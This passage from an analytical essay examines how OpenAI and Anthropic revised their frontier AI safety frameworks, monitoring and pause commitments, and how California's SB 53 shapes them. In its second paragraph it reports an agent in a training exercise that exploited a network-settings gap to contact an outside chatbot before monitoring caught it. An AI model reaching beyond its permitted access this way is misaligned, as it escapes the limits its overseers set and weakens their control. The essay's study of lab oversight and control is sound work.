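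On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra by the same definition of the Critical threshold that it had published in 2025. But it had changed its practices before finishing the framework meant to codify and govern them, which it was still working on in late September.

On 20 September, soon after the new practices began, an agent in a training exercise exploited a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reports OpenAI's account of what happened next. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

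This was a far better response than in July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. But in August OpenAI had announced that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, staff took about five times the allowed time.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would have saved little time in September unless people had also given the instruction sooner. The document also sets a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews give staff clearer points at which to stop, but they are process rules, and somebody still has to decide what result is good enough.

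### Drift or learning

The changes to the pause promises look like drift. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause under competitive pressure, without evidence that the commitment had been too cautious. OpenAI replaced a limit on remaining risk with a judgement about what was sufficient. Both companies left themselves freer to continue where their earlier policies might have forced them to stop.

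Drift in Rasmussen's sense is usually unintentional, whereas these companies announced and argued for their changes. That openness helps outsiders object, but it doesn't prove that the changes were safe, since NASA's engineers had also documented their reasons.

The record on safeguards is different. Anthropic strengthened them for Claude Opus 4 when it became unsure of the model's abilities, and OpenAI accepted delays and large computing costs over Astra. Some revisions also corrected mistakes, such as relying on capability tests of a model that had been trained to refuse. Those corrections were reasonable, so not every revision should be treated as a retreat.

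Safeguards have become stronger, but the models have also become more dangerous, so the margin may not have grown. Although Astra refused a larger share of harmful cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, each request it fulfilled could do more damage. Nobody has measured the combined effect well enough to say whether the company is further from the boundary than it was in 2025.

OpenAI's behaviour after July also fits Cook and Rasmussen's account of how organisations move their own limits. OpenAI tightened its limit in one step after a painful, public accident. Cook and Rasmussen would expect the limit to loosen again during a long quiet period, and the monitoring would be an obvious place to save money. If OpenAI is still paying for the monitoring after a year without a serious alarm, that will be better evidence of learning than anything it did in the weeks after the attack.

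### What legal force has changed

Companies made most of these promises before any law required them to have a framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them change those frameworks, including the limits in them. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework less than two months after the law took effect.

A precise promise also became riskier for a developer to make, so its lawyers would have good reason to prefer a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model if its filters fail in more than 2 of 500 attacks, and another promises only to make risks acceptably low. If testers break through three times, the first developer has to delay the release or risk a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second can argue that the result was acceptable.

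OpenAI has kept its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, separate from the Preparedness Framework, the policy it calls its foundation. In the legal document, OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements and define catastrophic risk differently. This separation lets the company experiment with stricter internal rules without making each one a legal duty. It also allows OpenAI to use cautious wording in the document regulators are most likely to enforce, and the missing risk tiers show how much discretion such wording can leave.

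There is no proof that legal risk caused any of these changes. Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation, not the risk of a lawsuit. The law has also made some limits firmer. For example, OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control, which its own policy had lacked. So far, the law seems to make developers cover more risks and account for what they promise, but it also gives them a new reason to promise less.

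SB 53 doesn't set the same stopping point for every developer. A law that did would address the companies' complaint about competitors, because a company could no longer defend crossing that point by citing a rival that was free to do so. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Nolan and Forlini reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in September for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating an international slowdown with China.
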